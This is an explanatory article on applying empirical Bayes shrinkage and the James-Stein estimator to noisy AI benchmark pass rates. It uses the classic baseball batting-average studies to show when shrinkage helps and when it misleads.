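# Estimating AI pass rates from partial evaluation runs with empirical Bayes shrinkage

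## The problem of judging a pass rate from few attempts

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks, grades each result as a pass or a fail, and reports the share of passes. People use this pass rate to decide which model to buy, release or keep training, but it is often noisy because it is based on very few tries. Empirical Bayes shrinkage is a statistical method that reduces this noise by moving each rate partway toward an average or prediction learned from the results on other tasks. Survey statisticians have worked with the idea since the 1970s. In its best-known test, shrunken early-season batting averages predicted baseball players' later averages better than the raw ones did.

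### The grid of tasks and attempts

A complete run fills a grid. Each row is a task, one benchmark item that the model passes or fails, and each column is an attempt, one independent try at it. With K tasks and m attempts per task, the grid has K × m cells. Here is a small invented one with holes in it:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
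| A | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | 3/5 |
| B | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0/5 |
| C | pass | pass | – | – | – | 2/2 |
| D | – | – | – | – | – | none |

The last column holds the raw pass rate, which is observed passes divided by observed attempts, with no adjustment. Statisticians also call this the direct estimate. The evaluator wants to know the true pass rate, which is the share of attempts the same fixed model would pass if it could try the task without limit. Nobody can observe this rate directly. A category such as algebra or web browsing also has a raw pass rate and a true one, and its true rate is the share the model would pass over unlimited questions of that type.

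Real evaluations tend to have many tasks and few attempts at each. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists the tests in the firm's current model index, including 66 terminal tasks with three attempts each, 40 physics problems with five, and 3,000 knowledge questions with one. A single attempt is common for agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, has 48 tasks and gives each agent one run per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers eight agent benchmarks, most of which record one trial per task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 tasks and five attempts at each, is an exception.

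A partial run can be missing whole tasks or some of the attempts at a task. Whole tasks, like task D, are missing when the evaluator sampled a subset or stopped before the end of the list. A task can also have too few attempts, as task C does without its last three, because the budget covered only a couple of tries or some tries crashed. Missing attempts make the estimate of a task's pass rate less precise. A missing task leaves no direct evidence about its pass rate, however many attempts are made at other tasks.

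Some scores are missing by chance. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of agent runs ran out of budget before they produced a score, and the same configuration would often finish on one run and not on the next. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count a missing score as a failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) drops runs interrupted by an outside API failure but scores runs in which the agent itself exhausted the memory. That seems right, since only the memory failure is evidence about the agent.

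Mostly, though, runs are partial because full ones are expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, at $715 to $935 in June 2026 prices, depending on which of three frontier models is used. Five attempts per task would cost roughly $3,600 to $4,700, and a team tuning an agent may repeat the benchmark dozens of times. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs over nine models and nine benchmarks. That covered one run of each combination tested. Eight runs of each would cost roughly $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

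### How far a raw rate can miss

Suppose a model passes 3 of 5 attempts at a task, a raw rate of 0.6. A single attempt at a task with true pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent attempts divides that variance by n. The square root of the result is the binomial standard error, the typical distance between the raw rate and the true one:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Evaluators do not know the true pass rate p, so they usually substitute the raw pass rate when they estimate the standard error, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does for pass-or-fail scores. For 3 passes in 5 attempts, the estimate is √(0.24/5), or about 0.22. For 30 passes in 50, it is √(0.24/50), or about 0.07. Ten times as many attempts reduce the error only about threefold, because it falls with the square root of n.

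The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed pass rate. For 30 passes in 50 attempts, it runs from 0.46 to 0.74, which is wide but usable. For 3 in 5, it runs from 0.17 to 1.03, although a pass rate can't exceed 1. A result of 3 in 5 also barely helps to distinguish a task the model usually fails from one it usually passes. A task with a true rate of 0.3 produces exactly 3 passes in 5 about 13% of the time, and a task with a true rate of 0.85 does so about 14% of the time. A result of 30 in 50 is more informative, because a task with a true rate of 0.3 produces it only about eight times in a million.

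The standard error formula is least reliable when all attempts pass or all fail. For 0 of 5 or 5 of 5, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that five attempts had determined the pass rate exactly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against this interpretation. They are right, since an AI with a true pass rate of 0.8 on a task passes all five attempts about one time in three.

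Whole-benchmark scores have the same kind of error. The best agent in *FrontierCS 2* passed 58% of its 48 runs, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Each run was on a different task, so if those tasks are a random draw from a wider pool of similar tasks, the standard error measures uncertainty about the agent's pass rate on that pool. The same formula would give the wrong standard error for the pool if the 48 runs had been repeated attempts at a few tasks.

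### Luck within tasks, differences between tasks

The raw pass rates of the tasks in a run differ for two reasons. Some tasks are harder for the model than others, which statisticians call the between-task spread. And even on a single task, some sets of five attempts go better than others by chance, which they call the within-task spread.

The two add up in a simple way. Each raw rate equals the task's true rate plus an error due to luck. That error averages zero whatever the true rate is, so it has no correlation with the true rate, and the variances add:

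variance of raw rates = variance of true rates + average of p(1 − p)/m

The luck term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the model is certain to pass or certain to fail every single task. Raw rates therefore always spread more widely than true rates. (The "always" holds on average over repeated runs. In one small run the luck can happen to cancel some of the real differences.)

In the extreme case, all tasks have the same true pass rate. If 100 tasks each have a true rate of 0.6 and get five attempts, about eight will show 5 out of 5 by chance, and about nine will show 0 or 1 out of 5. Anyone reading the results would think some tasks were solved and others were hard, and would start looking for reasons.

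Miller works through a milder case, in which the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average luck variance is 1/6 with one attempt per task, so luck accounts for two thirds of the variance in raw rates. Five attempts per task reduce the luck variance to 1/30 and its share to 29%. But a third of the tasks will still show all passes or all failures, although only a tenth have true rates below 0.05 or above 0.95.

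Luck also has a large effect on real agents' scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of a dozen agent set-ups on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero did not eliminate the variation. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Every run used the same tasks, so this variation is due to luck alone. The binomial standard error for 34.4% of 500 single attempts is 2.1 points, which includes both luck and real differences between tasks. The corresponding variances are 2.25 and about 4.5, so luck accounts for about half of the variance in this agent's one-attempt results. That share is only approximate because ten runs give an imprecise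 estimate of the standard deviation.

Confusing the spread between attempts with the spread between tasks leads to overconfidence. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got a mean pass rate of 0.48. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025. Grouping the results by task gives 0.073, almost three times as much, when the aim is to learn about the wider pool of tasks. Extra attempts reduce the effect of luck on those 20 tasks, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from sampling only 20 tasks.

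### Why an unbiased estimate can be a poor one

Imagine repeating the same partial run many times and writing down the estimate for one task each time. Bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and the true rate. Variance measures how much the estimates jump around their own average. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, combines them:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

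The raw pass rate is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance, which is 0.048 for a task with a true rate of 0.6 and five attempts. Suppose an evaluator ignores the results and guesses 0.5 for every task. The guess has no variance and a bias of −0.1 on this task, so its mean squared error is 0.01, almost five times smaller. With five attempts, the guess has a lower error than the raw rate on any task whose true rate is between about 0.30 and 0.70. It does much worse on a task with a true rate of 0.1, where its error is 0.16, compared with 0.018 for the raw rate.

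In Miller's example, where true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every task still beats using the raw rates when each task gets one attempt. The average squared error across all tasks is 1/12 for the guess and 1/6 for the raw rates. The two methods tie at two attempts, and at five the raw rates are well ahead, with an error of 1/30 against 1/12. Guessing 0.5 for every task is a poor way to run an evaluation, but its lower error at one attempt suggests that an evaluator with few attempts should be willing to accept some bias if doing so reduces variance enough.

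### Borrowing from the other tasks

A better guess than 0.5 would account for the kind of tasks these are. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the distribution of a task's plausible true pass rates before its results are known. Bayes' rule combines the prior with those results to give an updated distribution, called the posterior.

Milletarì and Kundu describe a toy population in which an agent's true pass rate is 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest. The agent passes exactly 3 of 5 attempts about 20% of the time on a 0.8 task and about 5% of the time on a 0.2 task. If it gets this result on a randomly drawn task, the odds that it is a 0.8 task therefore rise by a factor of four, from 1 to 3 to 4 to 3. The average true rate under the posterior is 0.54, a little below the raw 0.6. If three quarters of the tasks were 0.8 tasks instead, the same result would give posterior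 odds of 12 to 1 and an average of 0.75.

Results on other tasks show which true pass rates are common for the model, which helps an evaluator interpret a task with few attempts. This is called borrowing information across tasks. The evaluator does not know the distribution of true rates in advance and has to estimate it from the run itself, which is the "empirical" part of empirical Bayes. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to do this. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) applies the same reasoning to categories. A category with few results gives an imprecise estimate on its own, and a model that also uses results from other categories often reduces the variance but adds some bias. The bias is largest for a task that truly differs from the others, because borrowing pulls its estimate toward their rates and away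 from its own.

Borrowing information from other tasks to estimate one task's pass rate requires some reason to think the tasks are comparable. The usual condition is that they are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before the results distinguishes one task from another, so relabelling them would not change any prediction. For example, if the evaluator knows only that 40 tasks were numbered at random, any forecast for task 7 applies equally well to task 31. Exchangeable tasks can differ enormously in difficulty, as long as the evaluator has no information beforehand about which ones are harder.

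If the benchmark's author marks 20 of the 40 tasks "hard", including task 7, an evaluator who puts any trust in that judgement will lower the forecast for task 7 before the model has tried anything. Swapping the labels of task 7 and unmarked task 31 would now change both predictions, so the 40 tasks are no longer exchangeable, even though neither the tasks nor the model has changed. The tasks are still exchangeable within the marked half and within the unmarked half. If the model then passes task 7 in three of five attempts, the other 19 marked tasks are the natural ones to borrow from, because an average over all 40 would probably pull the estimate too high.

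## Why shrinkage predicts better: the baseball tests

Statisticians first worked out the theory of shrinkage for measurements with normal (bell-shaped) errors of known size, which are simpler to work with than passes and fails. Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that, with such data, someone estimating three or more quantities at once can do better than taking each measurement at face value. Five years later, Stein and a student, Willard James, published a simple formula for doing so. Batting averages are a good test of the formula because an early average gives the estimate and the rest of the season shows how good the estimate was.

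### Deriving the James-Stein estimator

The model has k units, which could be batters, tasks or categories. Unit i has a true value θᵢ, and its observation xᵢ equals θᵢ plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 1. If the errors share another known variance, dividing every observation by the standard error makes the variance 1.

Assume for now that the true values come from a normal distribution with known mean M and known variance A. This distribution is the prior. Consider an estimate that starts at M and moves a share w of the way to the observation:

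estimate = M + w(xᵢ − M)

It can go wrong in two ways. It picks up a share w of the luck in the observation, which adds w² to the average squared error. It also ignores a share 1 − w of the unit's real distance from M, which adds (1 − w)²A. The sum of the two is smallest at

w = A/(A + 1)

This is the own-data weight, and Bayes' rule gives the same weight for normal data. If the true values vary as much as luck does, so that A = 1, the best estimate is halfway between the overall mean and the raw observation. Its average squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the raw observation. If A is only 1/4, the own-data weight and the average squared error both fall to 0.2.

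Nobody knows A in practice, but the observations contain evidence about it. Luck and real differences add up in the same way as they do for raw pass rates, so the observations vary around M with variance A + 1. The sum of their squared distances from M,

S = Σ(xᵢ − M)²

therefore averages k(A + 1). The Bayes estimate puts a weight of 1/(A + 1) on M, and k/S looks like the obvious guess for it. That guess is too large on average, because S is sometimes small by chance and k/S then becomes very large. For normal data and at least three units, (k − 2)/S has exactly the right average. Substituting it gives the James-Stein estimator:

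estimate = M + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(xᵢ − M)

With ten units and S = 20, for example, the weight on M is 8/20, or 0.4, and the own-data weight is 0.6.

If the observations happen to lie so close together that S is less than k − 2, the formula gives a negative own-data weight, and a unit that scored above M gets an estimate below it. With ten units whose true values all equal M, this happens about 37% of the time. The positive-part estimator replaces a negative weight with zero. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) cites proofs that this always lowers the expected total error.

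M is usually unknown too. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested replacing it with the sample mean x̄. Observations lie a little closer to their own mean than to M, which costs one degree of freedom, so the constant becomes k − 3 and the method needs at least four units:

estimate = x̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/S)₊ (xᵢ − x̄), where S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The small plus sign means that a negative weight counts as zero.

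### What the theorem guarantees

The derivation used a prior, but the guarantee doesn't need one. James and Stein proved that for every fixed set of true values, however scattered, their estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations. Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, gives a short proof for the version that shrinks toward M = 0. Integration by parts shows that the expected total squared error of any smooth estimate is the average value of

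Σ(xᵢ − estimateᵢ)² − k + 2 Σ ∂estimateᵢ/∂xᵢ

The derivatives measure how strongly each estimate responds to its own observation, and therefore how much luck it lets in. For the James-Stein estimator the first sum equals (k − 2)²/S and the derivatives add up to k − (k − 2)²/S, which leaves

expected total squared error = k − average of (k − 2)²/S

The raw observations have an expected total of k. Since (k − 2)²/S is positive, James-Stein always has the lower total.

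How much lower the total is depends on the true values. If they all equal M, the total falls from k to 2. As they spread out, S grows and the gain shrinks, but it never becomes a loss. Efron and Morris give a bound for the version that shrinks toward the sample mean. For 18 units, it implies a reduction of at least 38% if the true values vary as much as luck does, and at least 14% if they vary four times as much.

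The theorem does not require the units to be related, but the gain is only worth having when they are similar. Pooling batting averages with unemployment rates would still reduce the expected total error, once the errors were on a common scale. But unrelated quantities are usually far apart compared with their errors, so S would be huge and the estimates would hardly move.

Shrinkage is guaranteed to lower the expected total error, but not the error for each unit. Efron simulated ten units 1,000 times, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for the nine ordinary units, but it nearly doubled the outlier's error, from 1.08 to 2.04. According to Efron and Morris, with k units, the expected error for a single unit can be as much as about k/4 times that of its raw observation. The guarantee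 therefore doesn't cover an evaluator who cares mainly about one unusual task.

The theorem also assumes normal errors with equal, known variances. Pass rates and batting averages meet neither condition, so we need data to tell whether the method works on them.

### Eighteen batters in 1970

Few statisticians used Stein's method in its first two decades. One reason, Efron and Morris thought, was a feeling that the gains could not be worth the trouble. They quote John Tukey, a leading statistician of the time, who had told a 1972 meeting that savings in practice would not exceed ten percent. (Tukey was talking about a method of Lindley's, but Efron and Morris considered it similar to theirs.)

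They responded with a test on baseball data. A batting average is a player's hits divided by at-bats, the turns at hitting that count toward the average, so it is equivalent to a raw pass rate. Albert (2024), in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, recounts how the two chose their sample. They wanted one extreme performer and picked Roberto Clemente, who had 18 hits in 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season. Because the estimator assumes equal variances, they then searched the *New York Times* for other players with exactly 45 at-bats and found 17.

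The binomial variance p(1 − p)/45 still depends on each player's unknown true average p. Efron and Morris removed most of that dependence by transforming each batting average y:

x = √45 · arcsin(2y − 1)

On this scale, the variance due to luck over 45 at-bats is close to 1 for any true average between 0.15 and 0.85, as the estimator requires.

For the 18 transformed averages, (k − 3)/S was 0.791, so S was about 19. Luck alone would have produced 17 on average, so the early averages were barely more spread out than those of 18 identical players would have been. The estimator therefore moved every average 79.1% of the way to the mean, leaving a weight of 0.209 on each player's own data. It predicted 0.239 for Max Alvis, who had the lowest early average at 0.156, and he hit 0.200 over the rest of the season. It predicted 0.244 for Thurman Munson, whose early average was 0.178, and he hit 0.316.

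Over all 18 players, the total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, a 71% reduction. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris also tried a variant, limited translation, that caps how far any one estimate can move. On the ordinary batting-average scale, Albert gives totals of 0.077 for the raw averages and 0.022 for the shrunken ones, nearly the same ratio, so the transformation isn't responsible for the result.

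The comparison understates the gain because luck also affected the rest-of-season results used to score the predictions. Players had between 70 and 586 at-bats in that period. Luck in those at-bats would add about 3 to the total error of any method, even one that used every player's true ability, so most of the 5.01 was probably unavoidable.

Predicting the same value for all 18 players, the average of their transformed values, would have given a total error of about 5.7. (Readers can check this with the data in pscl's *Batting Averages for 18 major league baseball players, 1970*.) So nearly all of the improvement came from moving toward the mean, and very little from choosing the right weight for each player's own data. Efron and Morris also say that they chose their examples because they expected the method to do well. The result is a good reply to Tukey, but 18 similar players with equal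 at-bats are an easy test of how to choose the weight.

### The 2005 season

*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) used a much harder test. It covered all 567 major league players, including pitchers, who had at least 11 at-bats from April to June 2005, and predicted how they would bat over the remaining three months of the season. Brown could check the predictions for the 499 who had at least 11 at-bats in those later months.

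Because at-bats now varied, so did the amount of luck in each average. Brown used a slightly different arcsine transformation, x = arcsin √((H + 1/4)/(N + 1/2)) for H hits in N at-bats, which makes the luck variance close to 1/(4N). If the true values have variance τ² on this scale, the own-data weight becomes

τ² / (τ² + 1/(4N))

The estimate for a player with few at-bats therefore moves further toward the mean than the estimate for a player with many. The James-Stein formula is an exception, because even Brown's version for unequal at-bats shrinks every player's average by the same proportion.

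Brown compared seven predictors. The raw average and the overall mean are the two extremes. Three methods assume that the true values follow a normal curve and differ in how they fit it:

- The method of moments subtracts the average luck variance from the observed spread, counting players about equally.
- Maximum likelihood picks the mean and variance that make the observed averages most probable.
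- The harmonic prior is a full Bayesian method, which averages over many possible means and variances rather than picking one pair.

The nonparametric method assumes no particular shape for the distribution of rates and works from a smoothed version of the observed averages. The seventh method is James-Stein.

Brown scored each predictor by taking its total squared error, subtracting the amount expected from luck in the later at-bats, and dividing by the same difference for the raw averages. Raw averages therefore score 1, and perfect knowledge of every player's ability would score about 0. The first three columns of results use three months of data.

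| Predictor | All players | Nonpitchers only | Pitchers only | All players, from one month | Nonpitchers, from five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.955 |
| Method of moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 | 0.240 | 0.904 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 | – | – |
| Nonparametric | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.944 |
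| Harmonic prior | 0.884 | 0.391 | 0.128 | – | – |
| James-Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.808 |

For all players together, the raw average did worst. Predicting the overall mean for every player would have done better, because ignoring the real differences between players adds less error than first-half luck does. By Brown's figures, luck adds an expected 1.80 to the total squared error of the raw averages on the transformed scale, while the real differences add about 1.49 to the error of the overall mean.

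Shrinkage could do much better than either, but the result depended on the method. The nonparametric method roughly halved the error, and James-Stein came close to it. Maximum likelihood, a textbook way to fit the model, scored 0.902. Both it and the harmonic prior did worse than the plain mean and only slightly better than the raw averages.

### Two kinds of player, and unequal playing time

Brown gives two reasons for these failures. One is that pitchers, whom teams select for their pitching, bat much worse than other players. In the first half of 2005, pitchers batted 0.153 on average, against 0.255 for everyone else. The distribution of batting averages therefore looks like two overlapping bells, which a single normal curve describes badly. The nonparametric method is the only one of the seven designed for such a distribution, and it did best.

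That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method of moments also assumes a single normal curve, and it scored 0.593. Brown attributes the gap between it and maximum likelihood to a correlation between at-bats and ability. All the shrinkage methods assume that the number of trials is unrelated to the true rate, but managers give better hitters more at-bats. Nonpitchers averaged 158 at-bats in the first half and pitchers 25. Even among nonpitchers, differences in at-bats accounted for about 18% of the variance in the transformed averages.

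This affects maximum likelihood most, because it gives players with many at-bats more influence on the estimated variance τ². These were the good hitters, whose averages lay close together, so the estimated variance was small and the method moved almost everyone nearly all the way to the mean. That mean was also too high for most of the players with few at-bats. It was about 0.266 when converted back to a batting average, while the simple average of the transformed values corresponds to about 0.238. As a result, many pitchers got predictions about 0.1 above what they would hit.

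A different way of scoring supports this account. When Brown weighted each player's error by first-half at-bats, so that regulars counted most, maximum likelihood improved from 0.902 to 0.607. James-Stein then did best, at 0.502. (One of Brown's summary remarks names the method of moments as the estimator that cannot cope with correlated at-bats. The results point to maximum likelihood.)

Economists have encountered the same problem. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, examines estimates of how well children from poor families do as adults in neighbourhoods across the United States. Neighbourhoods with better prospects tend to have fewer poor children, so their estimates are noisier. Standard shrinkage pulls these noisy estimates hardest, and toward an average that is too low for them. For a few of the outcomes studied, choosing neighbourhoods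 by their shrunken estimates picked worse places than choosing by the raw ones. Chen instead lets the mean and spread of the prior depend on the standard error. In simulations covering 15 outcomes, this method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. Standard shrinkage achieved 70% on average, and as little as 40% for some outcomes.

### Pitchers and nonpitchers apart

The simplest fix is to shrink pitchers and nonpitchers separately, each toward their own group's mean. Brown did this, and maximum likelihood's score improved to 0.398 for nonpitchers and 0.117 for pitchers. But predicting the group mean for every player did about as well as any shrinkage method. Among nonpitchers, the mean scored 0.378, and the five shrinkage methods ranged from 0.359 to 0.398. Among pitchers, the mean scored 0.127, and only maximum likelihood did better. The nonparametric method, which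 had done best for the whole league, came last of the five for pitchers at 0.212. Brown suggests that 81 players with unequal at-bats were too few for it.

Brown writes that James-Stein was the only method that did much worse than the mean for nonpitchers, but the table gives it the best score, 0.359. The table is probably right, because a later passage gives the difference between the James-Stein and mean scores as 0.019, which matches the table. The ranking means little either way. Differences between the methods had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.20 in Brown's simulations, so another season could easily reorder them. Brown thinks the simulations fully confirm only that the raw average is worse than every other method.

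Scores in different columns are not directly comparable because each column has its own raw error as the baseline, but Brown's figures for first-half luck allow a rough conversion. Predicting 567 players with just two numbers, one mean for pitchers and one for nonpitchers, leaves about 0.29 of the raw error for the whole league. The best method that doesn't separate the two groups leaves 0.508. Separating them reduces error more than the choice among all the estimators does.

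A method can also recover some of that knowledge from the number of at-bats. Weinstein, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean*, reanalysed the 2005 data with an estimator that groups players with similar numbers of at-bats and shrinks within each group. It scored 0.302 for all players without using data on who pitched, which they attribute to its ability to handle the link between playing time and talent. Its advantage disappeared when they analysed nonpitchers alone, where it scored 0.325, compared with 0.261 for an estimator that sets its amount of shrinkage by minimising an estimate of its own error.

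### One month and five months

With only April's results, the raw averages predicted poorly. The overall mean had a quarter of their error, and the nonparametric method had about a sixth. The gap was this large because individual averages are much noisier after one month than after three. The overall mean was no better a predictor than before, since an average over hundreds of players barely changes between one month and three.

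With five months of results, the raw average predicted almost as well as the mean, which scored 0.955, and James-Stein did best at 0.808. Brown restricted this test to nonpitchers with more than 25 at-bats, because few pitchers batted often enough in the last month to check the predictions. By then a player's own record deserved a good deal of weight, but combining it with the mean still worked better than using either alone.

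Brown also worked out how long it would take for players' raw averages to predict as well as the mean. Against the overall league mean, 3.6 months would be enough, because that mean is a poor guess for pitchers. Against the mean of their own group, nonpitchers would need about a season and a half of at-bats and pitchers about 3.4 seasons. Players' own records take longer to match the group mean when it already describes them well. An evaluator who groups tasks well should likewise expect to need more data on each task before its raw pass rate predicts as well as the group mean.

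### How an AI evaluation differs from batting

Major league hitters are similar in ability because teams have already removed everyone who can't hit. Over the rest of the 1970 season, the 18 batters' averages ranged only from 0.200 to 0.346. Benchmark tasks can differ far more, since a model may always pass some and never pass others. If true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each task gets five attempts, the best own-data weight is about 0.71, compared with the 0.209 that Efron and Morris used. Shrinkage would then reduce squared error by about 29%, which is useful but far less than the 71% reduction in the baseball example. If pass rates cluster near 0 and 1, the overall mean would also describe hardly any of the tasks, a stronger form of the problem with pitchers and nonpitchers.

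Batters also get many trials. Efron and Morris had 45 for each player, and Brown left out anyone with fewer than 11, partly because the arcsine transformation works poorly below about ten. Many AI evaluations make between one and five attempts per task, and a raw rate based on so few attempts can't be treated as roughly normal, even after a transformation. With a single attempt per task, the spread of true values can't be estimated, because every result is a zero or a one and the variance of the results depends only on the overall pass rate, however much the tasks differ. Categories with dozens of questions each are much closer to the baseball case.

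The stability of the rate being estimated also matters. Brown tested whether each player's chance of a hit stayed constant through the season, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. No player showed a detectable change between half-seasons or between months, but 32 of 419 did over ten-day periods. So the early and later averages measured nearly the same rate, and short streaks mostly averaged out. A fixed model's pass rate on a fixed task may be even steadier than a batter's chance of a hit, since a batter can get hurt or face a run of good pitchers. But a provider can update a hosted model in the middle of a run, and a task that uses live websites can suddenly become harder. Shrinkage can't correct for such a change, because the earlier results are evidence about a different pass rate.

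In agent evaluations, the number of attempts at a task can predict its pass rate, as at-bats predicted batting ability in 2005. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so they are more likely to exhaust the budget and end up with fewer scored attempts. Rerunning only the failures has the opposite effect, giving hard tasks more attempts. In both cases, a method that ignores the relationship can shrink toward the wrong average. Planning the same number of attempts for every task and scoring them all avoids the problem. Efron and Morris similarly used only players with exactly 45 at-bats.

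## Choosing what to estimate

Efron, Morris and Brown wanted to predict each player's average. Someone running an AI evaluation may want the equivalent, a pass rate for each task, or they may want a rate for each category, one score for the whole benchmark, or a score that would hold on similar tasks outside it. Shrinkage can improve estimates of task and category rates considerably, but it does almost nothing for the two overall scores. The best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks also depends on which of these the evaluator wants.

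### Why the overall score does not move

Suppose K tasks get m attempts each, and task i has raw pass rate yᵢ. Shrinking every rate toward the sample mean ȳ with own-data weight w gives

estimateᵢ = ȳ + w(yᵢ − ȳ)

Now average over the tasks. The differences yᵢ − ȳ add up to zero, so

average of the estimates = ȳ + w × 0 = ȳ

Shrinking the pass rates toward their mean ȳ leaves the average unchanged for any weight, because the decreases in the high rates exactly offset the increases in the low rates. If the untried tasks are exchangeable with the others, the best guess for each is ȳ, so including them doesn't change the average either. An evaluator who has finished 40 of 100 tasks will therefore report the same overall score with or without shrinkage.

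The proof assumes that every task has the same weight, w, and that the centre is exactly the sample mean, ȳ. Some methods of fitting a beta-binomial model give a slightly different centre. The average of the estimates then shifts by 1 − w times the gap between that centre and ȳ, which is usually small.

### Where the gain lies

Shrinkage improves estimates of individual task pass rates. For example, it reduces squared error by 29% when true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each task gets five attempts. It also improves category rates, especially in categories with few results. But shrinkage gives different weights to the raw rates of categories of different sizes, so combining their shrunken rates generally won't reproduce the overall raw score. The simplest approach is to compute the overall score from the raw results and use shrunken rates only for the categories.

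Evaluators also ask about the spread of task rates, for example how many tasks a model passes more than 90% of the time. Neither raw nor shrunken rates are a good estimate of this spread, because raw rates are too spread out and shrunken rates are too close together. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10% of tasks have a true rate above 0.9. After five attempts per task, about 17% have a raw rate above 0.9, because the model passed them every time. No task has a shrunken rate that high, since even five passes out of five shrink to 0.86. *Empirical Bayes methods for monitoring health care quality* (2020) warns, for comparisons of medical centres, that a histogram of shrunken estimates does not estimate the distribution of true effects.

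The 10% estimate is the average, over all tasks, of the posterior probability that a task's true pass rate exceeds 0.9. That probability is 47% for a task with five passes, 11% for a task with four, and under 2% for tasks with fewer. Evaluators can use the same fitted distribution to answer several questions of this kind. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a distribution fitted to five trials per task closely tracked results from 80 trials.

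Some evaluators want a single set of estimates that gives a reasonable pass rate for each task, as well as a reasonable ranking and histogram. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes a compromise called triple-goal estimation. This method estimates the distribution and the ranks separately, then assigns each unit (here, a task) the value at its rank in the estimated distribution. With a good prior, it does well on all three goals, though it is not the best method for any of them.

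### Unequal attempts

When some tasks have more attempts than others, there are two raw mean pass rates. The task-weighted mean averages the tasks' raw rates, so every task counts equally. The attempt-weighted mean divides total passes by total attempts, so a task with more attempts counts for more.

In a hypothetical run, a model passes 40 of 50 scored attempts on ten easy tasks, with five attempts per task. On ten hard tasks, most attempts run out of budget, leaving one scored attempt per task, and the model passes 2 of those 10. The attempt-weighted mean is 42/60, or 0.70. The task-weighted mean, which is what people normally mean by a benchmark score, is 0.50.

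Shrinkage now also moves the overall mean. With a prior strength of 2, the own-data weight is 5/7 for the easy tasks and 1/3 for the hard ones. Shrinking toward 0.50 gives average estimates of 0.71 for the easy tasks and 0.40 for the hard ones, so the overall mean is 0.56. Shrinking toward 0.70 gives an overall mean of 0.65. Both overall means are less accurate than the plain task-weighted mean. If the attempts had gone missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty, the shift would have been due only to chance, and giving more weight to the better-measured tasks could even have made the mean slightly more precise.

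Medical researchers face this choice when they randomise whole hospitals to a treatment. According to *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, the average over patients and the average over hospitals can differ when outcomes depend on hospital size. Mixed-effects models, which are closely related to shrinkage, can then be biased for both. If the goal is to count hospitals equally, averaging the hospitals' own averages avoids this bias, just as averaging each task's own pass rate does when the goal is to count tasks equally.

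Some evaluations deliberately give tasks unequal numbers of attempts. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes Neyman allocation, in which the evaluator runs a small first round on every task, then distributes the remaining attempts in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of each task's results. For pass-or-fail tasks, this gives more attempts to those with true pass rates near 0.5. The attempt-weighted mean would therefore drift toward 0.5, and only the task-weighted mean avoids this bias. The first round also has to be large enough to give usable estimates. If a model passes a task on both of its first two attempts, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the task gets no more attempts, though its true pass rate may well be 0.7.

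### The benchmark itself, or tasks like it

Milletarì and Kundu distinguish two overall scores that have the same estimate but different uncertainty. The first is the model's average true pass rate on the benchmark's own tasks, which an evaluator can estimate as precisely as the budget allows by making more attempts. The second is the average over a wider population of tasks that the benchmark represents. It stays uncertain however many attempts the evaluator makes at the benchmark's tasks, and more attempts also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks.

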